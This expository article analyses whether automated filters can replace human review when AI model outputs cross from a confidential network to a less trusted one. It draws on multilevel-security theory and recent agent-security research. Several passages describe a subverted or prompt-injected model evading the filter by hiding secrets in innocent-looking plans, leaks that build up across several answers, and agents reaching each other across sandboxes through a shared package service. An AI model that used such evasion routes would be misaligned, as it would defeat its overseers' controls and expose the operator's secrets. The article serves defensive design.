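# Automated release gates for AI outputs: when a filter can replace human review between security levels

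## Security levels, guards and the release of AI outputs

An automated release gate is a component that decides, without a person reading each item, whether an output from a sensitive computer system may pass to a less trusted system or person. Military and intelligence organisations have built devices to control what leaves their classified systems since the late 1970s. An early one sent outgoing email through a human review stage, and only later designs tried to release information automatically. Organisations that run AI models on confidential material now face the same problem with free prose, code and plans, which are harder to handle. Their fallback is per-item human review, in which a qualified person approves or rejects each output before it crosses. This takes skilled reviewers' time, and a model can write faster than any of them can read. Whether a gate can replace the reviewer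 depends on what anyone could learn about an output by inspecting it. The theory of multilevel security, which deals with information at several levels of sensitivity in shared or connected systems, is stricter about this than common sense would be.

### A model that has read the files

Suppose an engineering firm keeps its unreleased designs, test failures and supplier contracts on an isolated network, along with a language model that has read them all. On the firm's internet-connected office network, an ordinary AI agent (a language model with access to software tools) orders parts, books test benches and edits schedules. The agent sends questions to the isolated model, which returns answers and task plans, such as ordering forty of the steel valves, running bench 3 before bench 1, or postponing the supplier's visit. These plans help the agent work better, but each one draws on the confidential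 files, and an outsider who knew the firm a little might guess from the order of the benches that something had failed on bench 1.

The vocabulary comes from government security. The Australian Signals Directorate (2019), in *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions*, defines a security domain as a system or group of systems that operates under one consistent security policy and one organisation's control. The firm's isolated network is the high side, the more trusted or more sensitive domain, and its office network is the low side, the less trusted domain that receives from it. The model that writes the files is the producer, and the agent that receives them is the consumer. Each file carries a label, a machine-readable mark of its sensitivity, here either Confidential or Open. Downgrading means lowering a label so that less trusted parties may receive the information. The gate decides whether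 an output may pass to the low side.

In military usage, a guard is a device that acts as a gate between two networks. It is hardened against attack and passes only content that meets set checks. The complete assured system around it, including its filters and one-way links, is called a cross-domain solution. This system blocks all traffic by default and lets through only data that conforms to a policy its owners set in advance.

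### Why the Bell-LaPadula rules forbid the flow

The best-known formal treatment of secrecy in computers is *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973), written by two researchers at the MITRE Corporation, which worked under contract for the US Air Force. They wanted to certify that no one using a shared computer could gain access to information without the required clearance and need to know. Their model divides the system into subjects, which are programs running on behalf of users, and objects, which are files, data and programs. Every subject and object has a classification and a set of need-to-know categories. Bell and LaPadula were not interested in error rates, and wrote that a model of a secure system must "insist on absolute rather than probabilistic determinacy".

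The two rules named after them were developed across this report and its successors. $L(x)$ denotes the security level of $x$. Level $a$ is at or below level $b$ when $a$'s classification is no higher than $b$'s and $b$'s categories include all of $a$'s.

- No read up: a subject $s$ may read an object $o$ only if $L(o) \le L(s)$.
- No write down, also called the *-property or "star property": $s$ may write to $o$ only if $L(s) \le L(o)$.

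Now apply them to the firm. The producer has read a Confidential file, so its level is at least Confidential. It writes an answer, so the answer's level is at least the producer's. The consumer reads the answer, so the consumer's level is at least the answer's. Put together:

$$\text{Confidential} \le L(\text{producer}) \le L(\text{answer}) \le L(\text{consumer}) = \text{Open}$$

Confidential is above Open, so no choice of labels satisfies the chain. The consumer may not read the answer if it is labelled Confidential, and the producer may not write it if it is labelled Open.

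This derivation doesn't depend on the content of the answer, so the rules block the word "yes" just as they block a full copy of a supplier contract. They are this strict because they are designed for programs that nobody can trust to behave properly. Biba (1977), in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems*, restates the rules and notes that they keep information moving only upward in level even with such programs. A Trojan horse, a program with hidden malicious instructions, may run with the full clearance of the person who started it, but it still has no permitted way to write a secret where an uncleared reader could find it.

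The firm's agent can receive an answer only if the operator exempts some trusted component from the no-write-down rule. That component is the gate, which reads the Confidential answer, decides whether to release it and writes an Open copy. Changing the answer's label in place has the same effect, and designers of early secure systems argued over whether to allow it. The tranquility principle prohibits changing an object's level while the object is in use. McLean (1987) pointed out that the published formalism does not contain this principle, that one of its own rules for the Multics operating system breaks it, and that a model with no such exceptions would be too restrictive. The *Multics Design Document MDD-002* took a middle course, allowing a label, once set, to change only by privilege or when the system deletes or releases the object.

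McLean's paper is best remembered for System Z, an imaginary machine that lowers every label to the lowest level whenever anyone requests access, yet still satisfies the formal definition of a secure system. The example shows how little the Bell-LaPadula rules help with a release gate. They establish that the operator needs a component exempt from the rules, but they provide no way to determine whether a particular downgrade was justified. Guarantees that held without anyone examining content therefore now depend on that one component's judgement of content.

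### Biba's rules run the other way

Biba was concerned with sabotage. He considered a subsystem to have integrity if it could be trusted to follow a well-defined code of behaviour, and he made no claim about whether the code was good. An object's integrity level reflects the potential damage from improper modification, while its security level reflects the potential damage from disclosure, so the same file can rank high on one scale and low on the other.

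His strict integrity policy reverses the secrecy rules. In the notation of Young's university lecture slides, *Modeling Integrity*, a subject may read an object only if $i(s) \le i(o)$ and may write to it only if $i(o) \le i(s)$. Information may flow from high integrity to low, but never from low to high.

If the firm's high side is also its high-integrity side, Biba's rules permit the flow that Bell-LaPadula forbids, because the producer may write down and the consumer may read up. Bell-LaPadula allows the agent's question to travel from the office network to the producer, but strict integrity forbids the producer to read it. The same applies to a supplier's email or a web page that someone has copied onto the isolated network.

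Biba offered a gentler alternative, the low-water-mark policy. It allows the read and lowers the reader's integrity to match:

$$i'(s) = \min(i(s),\, i(o))$$

Under this rule, the producer's answers can be trusted no more than the least trustworthy thing it has read so far. Biba found this behaviour "rather disagreeable" because a program's level can only fall, so the program can lock itself out of objects it needs and must start afresh to recover. Another variant, the ring policy, lets a subject read anything but makes it responsible for validating what it reads. Most arrangements like the firm's will probably amount to the ring policy, whether or not anyone chose it. The producer reads questions and documents from everywhere and the consumer reads the producer's plans, so any protection has to come from checking.

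### System high, and the argument against automated downgrading

Operators run a machine "system high" when they do not rely on it to keep security levels apart. Every user must hold clearance for everything on the machine, and operators treat every item as being at the level of the most sensitive one. For example, they handle a canteen menu on a Secret machine as Secret.

The firm's producer is a system-high machine in this sense. It processes contracts, public datasheets and the agent's question together, and its output doesn't reliably show which of them influenced it. A true multilevel system would tag each piece of information separately, but the Australian Signals Directorate notes that such tags can be trusted only as far as the system can preserve their integrity and provenance for as long as the information exists.

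This leads to an argument that, if it holds, rules out automated gates for system-high machines. A filter has to judge an output by its features, such as its format, vocabulary or label. A feature can justify a lower label only if it indicates that the output contains no secrets. But the machine produced both the output and its features, and nobody has evidence that it kept the link between features and content intact. A faulty or subverted machine could give confidential content whatever features the filter accepts. On this argument, automated downgrading is unsound because passing the filter does not show that an output is free of secrets.

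Stated this flatly, the argument appears to be received wisdom with no canonical paper behind it. Its premise does have a primary source in work from the 1970s, which insisted that secrecy rules must hold even for programs that nobody can trust. The closest official statement to its conclusion is milder. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that there are effectively unlimited ways to hide data among valid data, so a cross-domain solution that handles complex data types is unlikely to eliminate the risk of exfiltration. It can only reduce the bandwidth of covert channels, which are paths that carry information though they were not designed to. Yet the same guidance lists export from the high side to the low side as an ordinary use of these systems. It therefore treats exfiltration as a residual risk that someone must estimate and accept, and does not prohibit export.

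The milder position is better supported, because the argument's last step is too strong. If the producer is only careless, features are still useful evidence, and a filter that catches contract numbers will stop a good share of accidental leaks. Features lose their value only when the producer may be working against the filter. Even then, a gate can limit what crosses by limiting how many different outputs it will pass. A gate that passes only "yes" or "no" lets through at most one bit in the content of each answer, and this limit does not depend on trusting the producer. A task plan in free prose has no comparably small limit. The argument therefore rules out the claim that an answer contains nothing secret, but a gate can still limit how much could have crossed.

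People who make the argument usually allow an exception for reliable human review. If the argument is right, this exception is hard to defend, because a reviewer looks at the same features of the same machine's output as a filter does. She may know things about the firm's secrets that no filter has on file, which helps her catch careless leaks, but that knowledge doesn't let her see what a subverted producer has hidden in an innocent-looking plan.

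### What "high-assurance" can mean

Everything in the last few paragraphs depends on how much one knows about the producer. The common term "high-assurance" causes confusion here because people apply it to systems on the high side for two quite different reasons.

One ground for trusting a system is evidence about the system itself, from testing, analysis or proof, that it behaves as its specification requires. Biba's report gives the classic standard for a reference monitor, the component that allows or denies each access in a secure computer. It must cover all accesses, be tamper-proof and be provably correct. The other ground is the system's placement on a protected network, in a locked building, among vetted staff.

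Official definitions make it easy to confuse trust with classification, since "high side" means both the more trusted domain and, typically, the more classified one. The Australian Signals Directorate cautions that trust and sensitivity may relate differently where integrity is the main concern, as in critical infrastructure. Biba had a reason to link the two for people, since someone whom the authorities trust not to divulge information is unlikely to sabotage it. But that inference is about vetted people. Installing a language model on an isolated network changes who can reach the model but gives no evidence about what it will write.

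The claims that one might make for the firm's gate divide accordingly.

| Claim | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| The label that the producer put on this answer is correct | Evidence about the producer |
| An answer in the right format, with no listed terms, holds no secrets | Evidence about the producer |
| The gate's error rate on last month's answers will hold next month | Evidence that the producer has not changed and does not adapt to the gate |
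| The consumer may act on a plan because it came from the high side | Evidence about the producer and about what it has read |
| Outsiders have had little chance to tamper with the producer | Placement, and control over what enters |
| Only a fixed set of answers can cross | Evidence about the gate alone |

Evidence about the producer is hard to obtain. The Directorate notes that high assurance becomes harder to establish as components grow more complex, and a large language model is very complex. The record with simpler software is also discouraging. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction*, a 2005 description of the field, reports that multilevel systems had rarely given their most demanding military and intelligence customers the security they wanted. A gate's safety case is much stronger if it relies on the last row of the table rather than the first two.

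### Two harms

An answer can reveal a secret to the consumer, or it can damage or misdirect the consumer. For example, a plan that has the agent order valves of the wrong pressure rating might wreck a test bench even if it contains no confidential information.

Work on cross-domain security has concentrated on protecting the high side. The Australian Signals Directorate lists three first-order threats: malicious content that passes upward, data that leaks downward, and malicious software that passes upward to cause a downward leak. All three harm the high side. The guidance elsewhere asks designers to protect systems in both domains, but the list omits harm by the high side to the low side. This omission may have mattered little when the low side was a person reading a formatted message, but it matters more when the low side is an AI agent that carries out the plans it receives. Biba's category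 of "indirect external threat" covers this case. In such a threat, one subsystem supplies another with a routine that behaves maliciously, which Biba compared to poison in someone's food.

Leaked secrets and misdirection require different checks. To catch a secret, a gate has to compare the answer with information that the high side holds and the low side should not have. Catching misdirection requires comparing the plan with what the consumer may safely do, and most of that information is on the low side. The firm can limit the damage from a bad plan by cutting the agent's permissions or requiring confirmation before it spends money, but neither measure helps once a secret has reached a machine with an internet connection.

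They also interact. The third threat on the Directorate's list is something that passes upward in order to cause a leak downward. It needs only a channel in each direction, and the firm's agent has both, because it sends questions in and gets answers back. A hostile instruction in a question or a supplier's document could cause the producer to try to evade the filter, in which case the features of an answer would no longer be evidence. How far the firm can rely on its gate to keep secrets in therefore depends partly on how well it controls what the producer reads.

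## Writing the release rule

The managers of the engineering firm would probably state their policy as "nothing sensitive may leave the isolated network". The gate cannot apply this rule, because whether a file is sensitive depends on facts outside the file. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, uses almost the same rule as an example of a constraint that formal policy languages cannot express. A faithful translation would give the same verdict as the original rule in every state the system can reach, but nobody can check that directly because the original wording is ambiguous. The firm therefore has to write a narrower rule itself, which will probably differ in places from what the managers meant.

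### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced noninterference, the usual formal starting point. Under noninterference, nothing the high side does may change anything the low side sees. This specifies a result, whereas the Bell-LaPadula rules specify a mechanism, namely which reads and writes to allow.

Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, gives the condition in a convenient form. A machine performs actions one at a time and returns an output for each. Every action $a$ belongs to a security domain, $\mathrm{dom}(a)$. The policy is a list of permitted influences, where $u \leadsto v$ means that the actions of domain $u$ may affect what domain $v$ sees. Let $\alpha$ be a sequence of past actions and $\mathrm{test}(\alpha, a)$ the output that action $a$ returns after that sequence. To get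 $\mathrm{purge}(\alpha, v)$, delete from $\alpha$ every action by a domain that may not influence $v$. The machine is secure if, for every $\alpha$ and $a$,

$$\mathrm{test}(\alpha, a) = \mathrm{test}(\mathrm{purge}(\alpha, \mathrm{dom}(a)),\, a)$$

At the firm, the isolated network may not influence the office network. Suppose an engineer on the isolated network records a failure on bench 1, the producer reads the record, and the agent then asks which bench to run first. Purging deletes the engineer's and producer's actions. The condition requires the agent to get the same reply with or without those actions, so the reply cannot depend on the failure and is no more useful than one from a model that had never seen the files.

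Every useful release violates noninterference, because the reply is useful only if the files affected it. Sabelfeld and Sands give ordinary examples in *Declassification*, a survey of formal definitions of controlled release. A program that publishes the average of a list of secret salaries violates noninterference, and so does a login screen that rejects a wrong password, because the rejection rules out one guess.

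*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents FIDES, a planner for AI agents. The paper rejects noninterference because it would effectively forbid an agent to write any public data after using a tool that may read secret data. FIDES instead uses a weaker rule, explicit secrecy, which blocks direct flows of secret data but not what an observer can infer from the order of the agent's actions. Explicit secrecy would be a poor choice for the firm, since the order of the benches may reveal the failure.

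### Flow through a named downgrader

The firm wants the isolated network $H$ to influence the office network $L$, but only through the gate $G$. If $\leadsto$ means "may directly influence", the policy is $H \leadsto G$ and $G \leadsto L$, without $H \leadsto L$. This policy is intransitive, so labels cannot express it. Rushby proved that multilevel schemes of labels and clearances can express exactly the transitive policies.

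The original definition fails on intransitive policies because purging is too thorough. It deletes everything $H$ did before comparing what $L$ sees, including actions whose results the gate has properly released. Rushby adopts a repair by Haigh and Young, which deletes an action only if no chain of permitted influences leads from it, through later actions, to the observer. With $\mathrm{ipurge}$ for this gentler deletion, the condition becomes

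$$\mathrm{test}(\alpha, a) = \mathrm{test}(\mathrm{ipurge}(\alpha, \mathrm{dom}(a)),\, a)$$

Suppose the producer writes one answer, the gate acts, and the producer writes a second answer. For an observer on the office network, $\mathrm{ipurge}$ keeps the first answer and the gate's action but deletes the second. The second answer must not affect the observer until the gate acts again.

Engineers cannot test every possible history, so Rushby also proved, with a machine-checked proof, that three conditions on single steps are enough:

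- The output that a domain gets from an action depends only on the part of the machine's state that the domain can see.
- An action leaves a domain's view unchanged unless the policy lets the acting domain influence it.
- When an action does change a view, the new view depends only on the old one and on what the acting domain could see.

The last condition is useful to the gate's designer. If the gate can read only the queue of outgoing answers on the isolated network, it cannot help anything outside that queue to cross.

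Intransitive noninterference restricts the route information takes, but not its content. Rushby notes that what the mediating components must do is a separate problem. A gate that copied every file to the office network would satisfy the condition. The condition is also lax about history, because once the gate has acted, $\mathrm{ipurge}$ keeps all of $H$'s earlier actions, even those unrelated to the item released.

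### What, who, where and when

Sabelfeld and Sands sort the published definitions by four questions: what a system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. They were writing about programming languages, but the firm can also use the questions as a checklist for its rules. For example, the first draft of one rule is "The gate may release the number of valves to order."

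This draft doesn't settle what the agent learns. Sabelfeld and Sands describe an observer's knowledge by grouping the possible values of a secret that she cannot tell apart. If a system releases only whether a secret number is odd or even, all even numbers still look alike to her, and so do all odd ones. In general, let $m \sim n$ mean that the rule allows nobody to distinguish secrets $m$ and $n$, and let $s(m)$ be what the low side sees when the secret is $m$. The system obeys the rule if

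$$m \sim n \;\Rightarrow\; s(m) = s(n)$$

If the firm rounds every order to a multiple of ten, someone who sees only the order can't distinguish between the stock levels that lead to it. Grouping values this way also helps identify releases that only seem harmless. A rule that lets the agent learn twice the number of failed tests also lets it learn the number itself. A rule that lets someone test whether a secret equals a chosen value lets them learn the whole secret in principle, because they can try each value in turn, though this is slower than being told it.

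The draft also doesn't specify who chooses the figure that goes into each answer. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a shop that may log up to four digits of a card number for each purchase. An attacker who can pick the digits can collect the whole number over several purchases without breaking the rule. If the firm's agent can choose the figure, it can reveal a whole test report over several answers in the same way. The purchasing manager should therefore choose the figure in advance.

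For the "where" part of the rule, the firm can require that only the gate releases the number, and only in the quantity field of an order form. The rule needs a separate line for the recipient, because "where" in this scheme means a place in the system. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, counts sending accurate data to the wrong recipient as a possible violation even if nothing has leaked in the information-theoretic sense.

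Conditions on when may refer to another event, such as a confirmed payment, or to the time an attacker would need to compute the secret. The firm needs only the first kind, and its rule now reads:

> After each Friday's stock count, the gate may send the purchasing agent one multiple of ten, from 0 to 200, in the quantity field of the order form. The stock program computes this number from the stock file, using the formula the purchasing manager approved.

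A program can apply almost all of this. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for a runtime that executes AI agents, goes further and ties each approval to one actor, one destination, one exact payload and particular versions of the source data and the policy. An approval of last week's number therefore does not cover this week's. The design does not control what the recipient does with the number afterwards, and the firm's gate cannot either.

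Sabelfeld and Sands also propose sanity checks for definitions of release. One is that a system with no permitted releases should satisfy plain noninterference. Another, non-occlusion, is that a permitted release must not mask a different leak. Two published definitions they examined, delimited release and qualified robustness, fail the non-occlusion check. The firm could make the same mistake by testing that the quantity on each order form is correct but never looking at the delivery notes.

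### Robust declassification

The card-number example shows why it matters who controls a release. Zdancewic and Myers formalized this as a requirement called robust declassification ("declassification" is the research term for downgrading). *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025) states that two runs of a system that differ only in what the attacker does must release the same information. An untrusted attacker must not influence what is released or when.

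The valve rule satisfies robust declassification because whoever controls the agent cannot change the formula, the day or the number. An ordinary question-and-answer service fails because changing the question changes the answer. Taken strictly, robust declassification rules out any service that lets an untrusted consumer ask a high-side model any question it likes.

A trusted party can partly get around this by endorsing a piece of untrusted input, which means treating it as trusted for one limited purpose. For example, the firm might let the agent choose among ten approved questions, so that an attacker who controlled the agent could influence only which question it chose. FIDES uses a similar idea when an agent has to act on untrusted text. A separate model reads the text and can answer only yes or no, which limits the text's influence to one bit. The operator's policy may then let the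 agent act on the answer.

A supplier's email on the isolated network can steer the producer, just as the agent can, and the answer's text may not show it. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) addresses the reverse problem of keeping untrusted text from directing an agent's actions. Its system tracks influence as well as copied words. If an attacker's text caused the agent to pick a tool, the system attributes the choice to the attacker, even when the tool's name comes from a trusted list. A gate that enforced robust declassification would need equivalent records for every answer, which requires carrying labels through the producer's computation.

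Robustness does not limit how much is released. Sabelfeld and Sands point out that, under the definition, any leak counts as intended as long as an active attacker cannot affect it. A script that posted every supplier contract to the office network each Monday would be robust. The firm therefore needs a limit on what may cross as well as robustness.

### Rules that no single item can settle

So far the gate has checked each answer using only the answer itself and a note of where it came from, but some reasonable rules cannot be applied that way.

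*Agents That Know Too Much* distinguishes inference from composition. Inference occurs when someone can deduce a fact from a single response that does not state it, as with the order of the benches. Composition, which security engineers call aggregation, occurs when the fact emerges only from two or more responses. According to the survey, controls on individual steps address composition less than any other outcome.

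For example, the firm might be testing eight prototypes, A to H, one of which has failed. The identity of the failed prototype is secret. A competitor has heard of the failure and knows from brochures which bench, valves and seals each prototype uses. He obtains three answers and correctly assumes that the failure prompted all of them.

| Released answer | Prototypes that fit it |
|---|---|
| "Bench 1 is free for the next two weeks." | A, B, C, D |
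| "Order forty steel valves." | A, B, E, F |
| "Postpone the seal supplier's visit." | A, C, E, G |

Each answer alone leaves him four candidates, any two leave two, and all three leave only A. If the firm's rule is that nobody outside may narrow the failure to one prototype, each answer passes on its own, but the three together break the rule. The gate would have had to stop the third answer, whichever it was.

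To apply such a rule, the gate needs a record of everything it has released to every consumer, since the three answers may go to three different agents. It also needs an estimate of what outsiders already know, and that estimate will always be incomplete. A refusal can also reveal information, unless the gate would have refused every possible answer to the same question.

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) measured how well language models block queries whose answers are harmless separately but sensitive when combined. In its 119 scenarios, each of several agents held a harmless table, such as customer names, purchases or insurance claims, and another model questioned them in turn. In one case, the tables together revealed that a man with no diagnosed heart condition was monitoring himself for heart trouble. Using ordinary step-by-step reasoning about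 each query, two of the models tested, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, blocked only 31 to 39 per cent of sensitive queries.

When the agents also estimated what the questioner already knew and what it might be after, they blocked 89 to 97 per cent. But their success rate on harmless tasks fell to 53 to 62 per cent, from 65 to 76 per cent with lighter defences. A third arrangement pooled the agents' query histories and let any agent veto a reply. It blocked 86 to 90 per cent and kept success on harmless tasks at 66 to 70 per cent. The tables were synthetic and the researchers gave the attacker a correct plan, so the leak rates are close to a worst case. Newer models may do better. Pooled histories should also help a gate, which already has access to all outgoing traffic.

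Numerical limits on individual outputs may not be enough to protect secrets. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) analyses chains of agents in which each one works on the previous one's output. Even if every agent's output reveals only a bounded amount about that agent's own secrets, the whole chain can reveal much more than the separate bounds suggest.

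Sensitivity can also depend on a statement's source and date. "The valve leaks above 40 bar" is harmless if the producer took it from the manufacturer's public datasheet but confidential if it comes from the firm's own tests, and a gate can't tell which from the words alone. The launch of prototype A is secret only until the press release, so a gate with an outdated list of public facts will make false holds. A false release is more awkward, because a rumour may already be in the newspapers and an answer from the high side that repeats it confirms it.

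### Which outputs a program can decide

FIDES ranks output types by how much information they can carry, with yes/no values lowest, then choices from a fixed list, then free text. The table extends this ranking to other kinds of model output, ordering them by how much of a release rule a program can decide. The order of the last few rows is a matter of judgement.

| Output | What a program can readily check | What a complete check would also have to establish |
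|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, or a choice from a list | The value is on the list | The rule permits an answer to this question, and earlier answers do not combine with it to reveal a secret |
| Numeric record with fixed fields | Type, range and precision of each field | Each number comes from the approved calculation, and nobody can work back from the record to a secret |
| Templated text | The fixed wording, and the value in each slot | The choice of template and the slot values together reveal no more than the rule allows |
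| Free prose | Length, characters, listed terms | No reader, whatever she already knows, can learn a protected fact from what the text states, implies or leaves out |
| Source code | Syntax, named libraries | The code does nothing forbidden on any input, and its constants, comments and design reveal no secret |
| Images | File format, dimensions | Nothing that a viewer could recognise is secret, and the pixel values carry nothing that a viewer would miss |
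| Model weights or embeddings | Number and type of values | Nobody can recover protected training data or source text from the numbers by any method |

Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text or image, and weights are the numbers a model learns in training. People cannot read either, so the firm has no obvious way even to describe a forbidden value.

Small outputs are easier to approve or reject, but they are not necessarily safer. The answer to "Has prototype A failed?" is only one bit, but it is the firm's most valuable secret. Short lists are attractive because people can review every possible case in advance. Ten approved questions with five possible answers each make fifty pairs, which staff can read once. The gate then only has to look up each answer and keep its record of past releases. An output with six fields of a thousand possible values each has $10^{18}$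 possible contents, which is too many to review, so the firm must rely on an argument about how the stock program calculates the numbers.

Format filters enforce most of the rule in the first three rows. Further down, a valid format is weak evidence that an output is acceptable. Santos-Grueiro treats software patches, database queries and configuration files as payloads with effects, which need their own validator to limit where each may go and what it may do. In 400 test tasks on code repositories, the system let no unauthorised effect through, and the agents completed 231 tasks safely. The gate guaranteed that any effect that took place was the one authorised, but the validator had to judge which effects were acceptable. Sabelfeld and Sands note that a mechanical procedure typically cannot even list programs that are equivalent in meaning, so the firm's gate cannot, in general, approve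 new code by recognising that it behaves like old code.

For outputs whose meaning matters, Agent libOS lets a classifier block a release or pass it to someone else for a decision, but never approve one. The firm could follow the same principle with prose, but much of what its producer writes doesn't need to be prose. For example, "Order forty of the steel valves" could be sent as one part number and one quantity.

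## Reducing what has to be released: separate models and tracked labels

The purchasing manager could reduce the valve order to one number because the agent's need was predictable. Most of the agent's questions are less predictable, but many have nothing to do with the confidential files. For example, the thread size of a steel valve is in the manufacturer's public datasheet. But if the producer has read everything on the isolated network, even that answer counts as Confidential and has to go through the gate. The firm can avoid this check by sending such questions to a model that has never read a confidential file, or by recording which data went into each answer.

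### One model per level

Organisations that could not get a trustworthy multilevel computer have long run a separate computer for each level, an arrangement known as multiple single-level. The firm can do the same with its language model. It runs one instance on the office network, with access to Open documents only, and another on the isolated network, with access to everything. The agent puts its questions to the office instance. The Bell-LaPadula chain, which had no solution for a single producer, now has one:

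$$L(\text{documents}) = L(\text{instance}) = L(\text{answer}) = L(\text{consumer}) = \text{Open}$$

The answer was never Confidential, so nobody has to downgrade it. This holds even if the office instance is faulty or subverted, because it has no secrets to leak, though it can still give the agent a bad plan.

A search program can produce much the same separation when people with different clearances share one model. Many such systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds documents relevant to a question and adds them to the model's prompt. The program can compare each document's label with the consumer's clearance and remove any the consumer may not read before adding the rest to the prompt. In *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024) recommend this filtering whenever the operator knows the required output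 label in advance, and suggest giving unlabelled documents the most restrictive label.

Both arrangements fail if confidential data reaches the model by another route, such as a saved conversation, a cache of earlier answers or a shared service. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident at OpenAI in which agents in separate sandboxes (isolated test environments) communicated through a shared software package service. If the firm wants both instances on one machine, it needs something like a separation kernel, a small program that divides a computer into isolated parts.

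Information can also leak through the model's weights. If the firm fine-tunes a model (trains it further) on its test reports, the model may be able to reproduce parts of them, and nobody can tell which parts by looking at the weights. The weights therefore carry the highest label in the training data, and so does every answer, however carefully the search program selects documents. Unlearning, which is further training meant to remove knowledge, does not reliably solve this. Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026), in *Capability-Gated Language Models*, note that researchers have repeatedly recovered "unlearned" knowledge by fine-tuning or by probing the model's internal state. The office instance should use public weights, or weights that the firm has fine-tuned only on Open documents.

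Running separate models takes more hardware. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each needs 140 gigabytes of memory for its weights alone, so two instances on separate networks need 280 gigabytes. Need-to-know categories can multiply the number of instances. Five projects with a category each give 32 possible combinations, although the firm only has to serve the combinations its consumers hold. Requests at different levels can share one copy of public weights if the operator trusts the software that keeps their contexts apart. Each fine-tuned version needs its own copy, and staff must train, test and update it.

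The larger drawback is probably lost insight. The office instance has no information about the failure on bench 1, so it will book bench 1 for Monday.

### Several settings for one set of weights

Capability gating is meant to serve users with different permissions from one model. Vanagas and colleagues give each user a profile, a list of settings that switch off parts of the model for that user's requests. A gateway outside the model ties the profile to the user's identity. They rewrote 84 weight matrices in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, as ordered components and gave each matrix ten settings, where a lower setting keeps fewer components. This allows $10^{84}$ profiles. They searched for profiles that lowered the model's scores on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry or cybersecurity without lowering its scores on other subjects.

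The profiles had small effects on held-out questions. The biology profile lowered biology accuracy from about 65 to 61 per cent, and the chemistry profile lowered chemistry accuracy from about 48 to 43 per cent, where guessing would score 25. The cybersecurity profile raised accuracy by one point. The chemistry profile had lowered accuracy by 16 points on the questions that guided the search, so most of its apparent success came from fitting the profile to those questions.

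Combining profiles also causes problems. A user barred from two subjects gets the lower of the two settings at each matrix. In held-out tests, combining profiles tended to strengthen the suppression but could damage unrelated abilities. Suppose the model favors the right answer by a margin of 1.0 and each profile reduces that margin by 0.6. Either profile alone leaves a margin of 0.4 and a correct answer, but both together leave −0.2 and a wrong one. In SmolLM2-1.7B, a second small model, no single profile lowered scores on unrelated subjects by more than 1.6 points, but three together lowered them by 17.1.

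Vanagas and colleagues claim only average-case protection against users who can send queries but cannot alter the weights. Their profiles suppress subject knowledge in the weights, but not information from a test report in the prompt. Based on these figures, the firm could not treat a gated model's answers as Open if it had trained the model on confidential files.

### Label creep

The firm could instead keep its single producer and have ordinary software track what the producer reads. Under the standard rule, an output inherits the highest label among its inputs. Let $C$ be the set of items in the model's context and $\ell(c)$ the label of item $c$. The label of the output $y$ is then

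$$L(y) = \bigsqcup_{c \in C} \ell(c)$$

where $\bigsqcup$ stands for the lowest label that is at or above all the others. The rule is harsher for language models than it looks, because the context usually includes the whole conversation so far.

| Agent's request | New document in the context | Label of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is the valve's thread size? | Manufacturer's datasheet (Open) | Open |
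| Which bench is free on Monday? | Failure report for bench 1 (Confidential) | Confidential |
| Convert 40 bar to psi. | None | Confidential |
| What was that thread size again? | None | Confidential |

The last answer may match the first word for word, but the failure report was in the context when the model wrote it, and the tracking software cannot rule out that the report influenced it. This is label creep, in which one secret document raises the label of every later answer until someone starts a new conversation. If the producer has saved notes to a long-term memory, the new conversation may also become Confidential as soon as the model reads them. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep data between queries, stores each item's label with the item so that secrets stay labeled.

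Labels that list authorised readers also become more restrictive as documents are combined. Suppose purchasing, testing and legal staff may read one document, while testing, legal and finance staff may read another. Only testing and legal staff may read a text that draws on both, and if it draws on a few more documents, nobody may be authorised to read it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion and treats tracking labels through a language model as an open problem, because the model mixes everything in its context. Labelling each paragraph separately would not be enough, since the model still uses all the paragraphs to generate each word.

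### Dropping the labels that made no difference

Siddiqui and colleagues try to reduce label creep by keeping only the labels of documents that influenced the output. Their procedure answers each question twice:

1. The model answers question $x$ from the full context $C$, which gives a first answer $y$.
2. The software removes every document above some lower label $L'$, leaving $C_{L'}$, and measures how probable the model finds $y$ from what remains.
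3. If $y$ is still nearly as probable, the model answers the question again from $C_{L'}$ alone.
4. The software discards $y$ and returns the new answer $y'$ with the label $L'$.

The test in the third step is

$$U(y \mid x, C) - U(y \mid x, C_{L'}) \le \lambda$$

Here $U$ is the negative of perplexity, a measure that is higher when the model assigns a text lower probability, and $\lambda$ is a tolerance that the operator chooses. The software tries successively lower labels and keeps the lowest ones that pass. With two levels this takes little extra work, but with many incomparable labels the number of model calls can grow exponentially with the number of documents.

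The researchers tested the method on Llama-2, a family of models from 2023. One test had 64 questions about invented personal records, with 14 separately labelled documents in each context. The method found exactly the right labels for 86 per cent of the questions. Asking the model which documents it had used worked for only 2 per cent with the smaller model and 13 per cent with the larger one. With the smaller model, the method correctly lowered the label for questions about news articles in 57 per cent of the 647 cases where this was possible. In 23 per cent of the cases where it lowered a label, it dropped one that the answer needed. Two of the three test sets used labels for trustworthiness rather than secrecy, though the procedure is the same for both.

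Wrongly dropping a label doesn't put secrets from the removed documents into the second answer, $y'$, because the model wrote it without them. At worst, $y'$ is poorer than the first answer. The guarantee depends on correct input labels and on software that returns only $y'$, not on the influence estimate, so a hostile document cannot get its contents into $y'$ by manipulating that estimate.

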